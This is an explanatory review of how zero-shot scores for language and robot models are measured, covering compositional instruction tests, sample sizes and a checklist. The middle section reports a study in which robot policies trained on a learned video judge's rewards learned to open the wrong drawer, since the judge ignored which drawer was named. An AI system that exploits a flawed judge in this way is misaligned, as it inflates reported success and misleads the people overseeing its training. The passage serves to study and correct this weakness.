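Liu's team tested language models on 85 situations recorded with a real robot. The models read a text description and chose objects or actions from a list, but no robot carried out their choices. One instruction combined a number, an exclusion and a prohibition: "Choose exactly 1 object: object_4; exclude object_2 and never inspect object_3." Other tests covered each of these requirements separately.

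| Model | Separate parts | Joint tasks | Conditional composition success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 0.994 | 0.949 | 0.818 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.978 | 0.836 | 0.610 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.878 | 0.828 | 0.929 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.844 | 0.645 | 1.000 |

Mistral was right on almost 98% of the separate parts but often failed to combine parts it had solved, which is the failure the measure is designed to find. This matters because the instructions are easy, and the example even names the object to choose.

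Qwen has the best conditional score and the worst score on joint tasks. When an instruction combined an exclusion with a prohibition, it chose correctly only 5% of the time. It failed so many of the parts that many joint tasks probably dropped out of the conditional calculation, leaving the ones that were easy for it. A perfect conditional score therefore means little without the ordinary score and the number of tasks used to calculate it.

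Liu and colleagues also measured whether a model keeps the right choice when only the wording changes, and whether it switches to the new right choice when the meaning changes. All four models were better at keeping than switching. GLM-5, for example, scored 0.961 on keeping and 0.843 on switching. A test that only changed the wording of instructions would have missed the models' weaker performance on switching.

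### When a model judges the robot

All these measures depend on knowing whether the robot succeeded. In a simulation, a program can check the exact position of every object. Outside simulation, having people watch the videos is slow, so researchers increasingly use models that score how well a video matches the instruction. SIMA 2's training in ASKA relied on this kind of automatic scoring.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, tested such a judge, Robometer, on a robot that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Some runs succeeded. In others, the robot failed and pulled open the upper drawer instead. Robometer receives eight frames from a run and returns a probability of success. Luo's team scored the same 3,584 runs several times and changed only the instruction given to the judge:

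| Instruction given to the judge | Average score when the middle drawer opened | Average score when the robot opened the upper drawer instead |
|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 0.679 | 0.619 |
| Open the top drawer | 0.747 | 0.602 |
| Pick up the cup | 0.012 | 0.017 |

In the first row, opening the wrong drawer scored almost as high as success. In the second row, the runs that opened the middle drawer should have received low scores, but their scores went up. The judge distinguished opening a drawer from picking up a cup, but it did not check which drawer the instruction named. A second judge, RoboReward-8B, made the same mistake.

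The usual accuracy check does not show this. For the robot's initial policy, the judge scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. In 352 of the 424 failures, the robot never opened either drawer far enough to count, and the judge easily recognised those. It scored successes above runs that opened the wrong drawer only 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

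The error gets worse if the same judge provides the reward for reinforcement learning. Training with Robometer's scores as the reward raised successes by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training with the simulator's measurements as the reward raised successes by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which could be chance. On a physical robot, policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 10.0% for policies trained with the simulator's measurements.

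Luo and colleagues largely removed the problem by changing the images the judge scored. After each simulated run, they put every object that the instruction didn't name back where it had started, rendered the images again and had the judge score those. Opening the upper drawer then earned nothing, because the new images showed it in its original position. Policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials on the physical robot.

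### Other reasons to doubt a score

A test task can be too close to training, as with the air fryer recordings in π0.7's training data. A new object may also be easier to handle than a familiar one. Fang's team found that policies generally grasped a drinks can more reliably than a carrot, although the fine-tuning data contained carrots but no such can. Success with a new object is more convincing when researchers also report results for a familiar object that is about as hard to grasp.

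Outsiders often can't check what a pretrained model was trained on. Fang's team could not inspect the private robot data behind π0, so they counted an object as new if it was missing from the public dataset they used for fine-tuning. They also trained a second version whose only robot data was that public dataset. It finished 48.9% of tasks, versus 30.4% for the version with private pretraining. Hidden robot data therefore can't explain the second version's success, but its vision-language component had still learned from web data that nobody searched for the test objects.

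Small samples can hide a real effect or suggest a false one. In an early trial on the physical robot, Luo's team ran 40 attempts per policy and found that wrong-drawer failures rose from 22.5% to 37.5% after training with Robometer. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be chance. They could establish the effect only with 120 attempts per condition, spread over three separately trained policies for each reward.

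The number of trained policies matters because two training runs of the same design can score very differently, as they did for yellow squares on gSCAN. Wang and colleagues evaluated each policy with three random seeds but trained it only once. Their margins of error therefore measure how much the score varies between sets of attempts, but not how much it would vary between training runs.

The number of instructions also matters. In a small test by Guo's team, a real robot succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts with eight familiar instructions and 6 of 40 with eight new ones. Four of those six successes came from a single instruction, "pick up the blue cube". The new instructions were also not matched in difficulty to the familiar ones, so the drop from 50% to 15% is only a rough estimate of the generalisation gap.

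A different problem with comparing agents to people is that people learn during the test. A person's average score over ten tasks mostly reflects how well they do after practice, so DeepMind counted only first attempts by the people it compared with SIMA 2. Time limits or awkward controls can have the opposite effect and lower people's scores.

### A checklist for zero-shot scores

1. What was new: the wording, a word, a combination, the layout or the movement? Which training data did the researchers check to establish this?
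2. What would an agent score by guessing, by repeating its favourite action, or without the instruction?
3. Did the researchers change the instruction while keeping the scene fixed, and how often did the agent get both versions right?
4. When the agent failed, did it go for the wrong target or mishandle the right one?
5. Could it do the trained tasks, and each part of a combined task on its own?
6. Who or what judged success, and did the judge check which object the instruction named?
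7. How many separately trained policies, scenes and instructions does the score cover?
8. If there is a human score, does it count only first attempts, under the same conditions?
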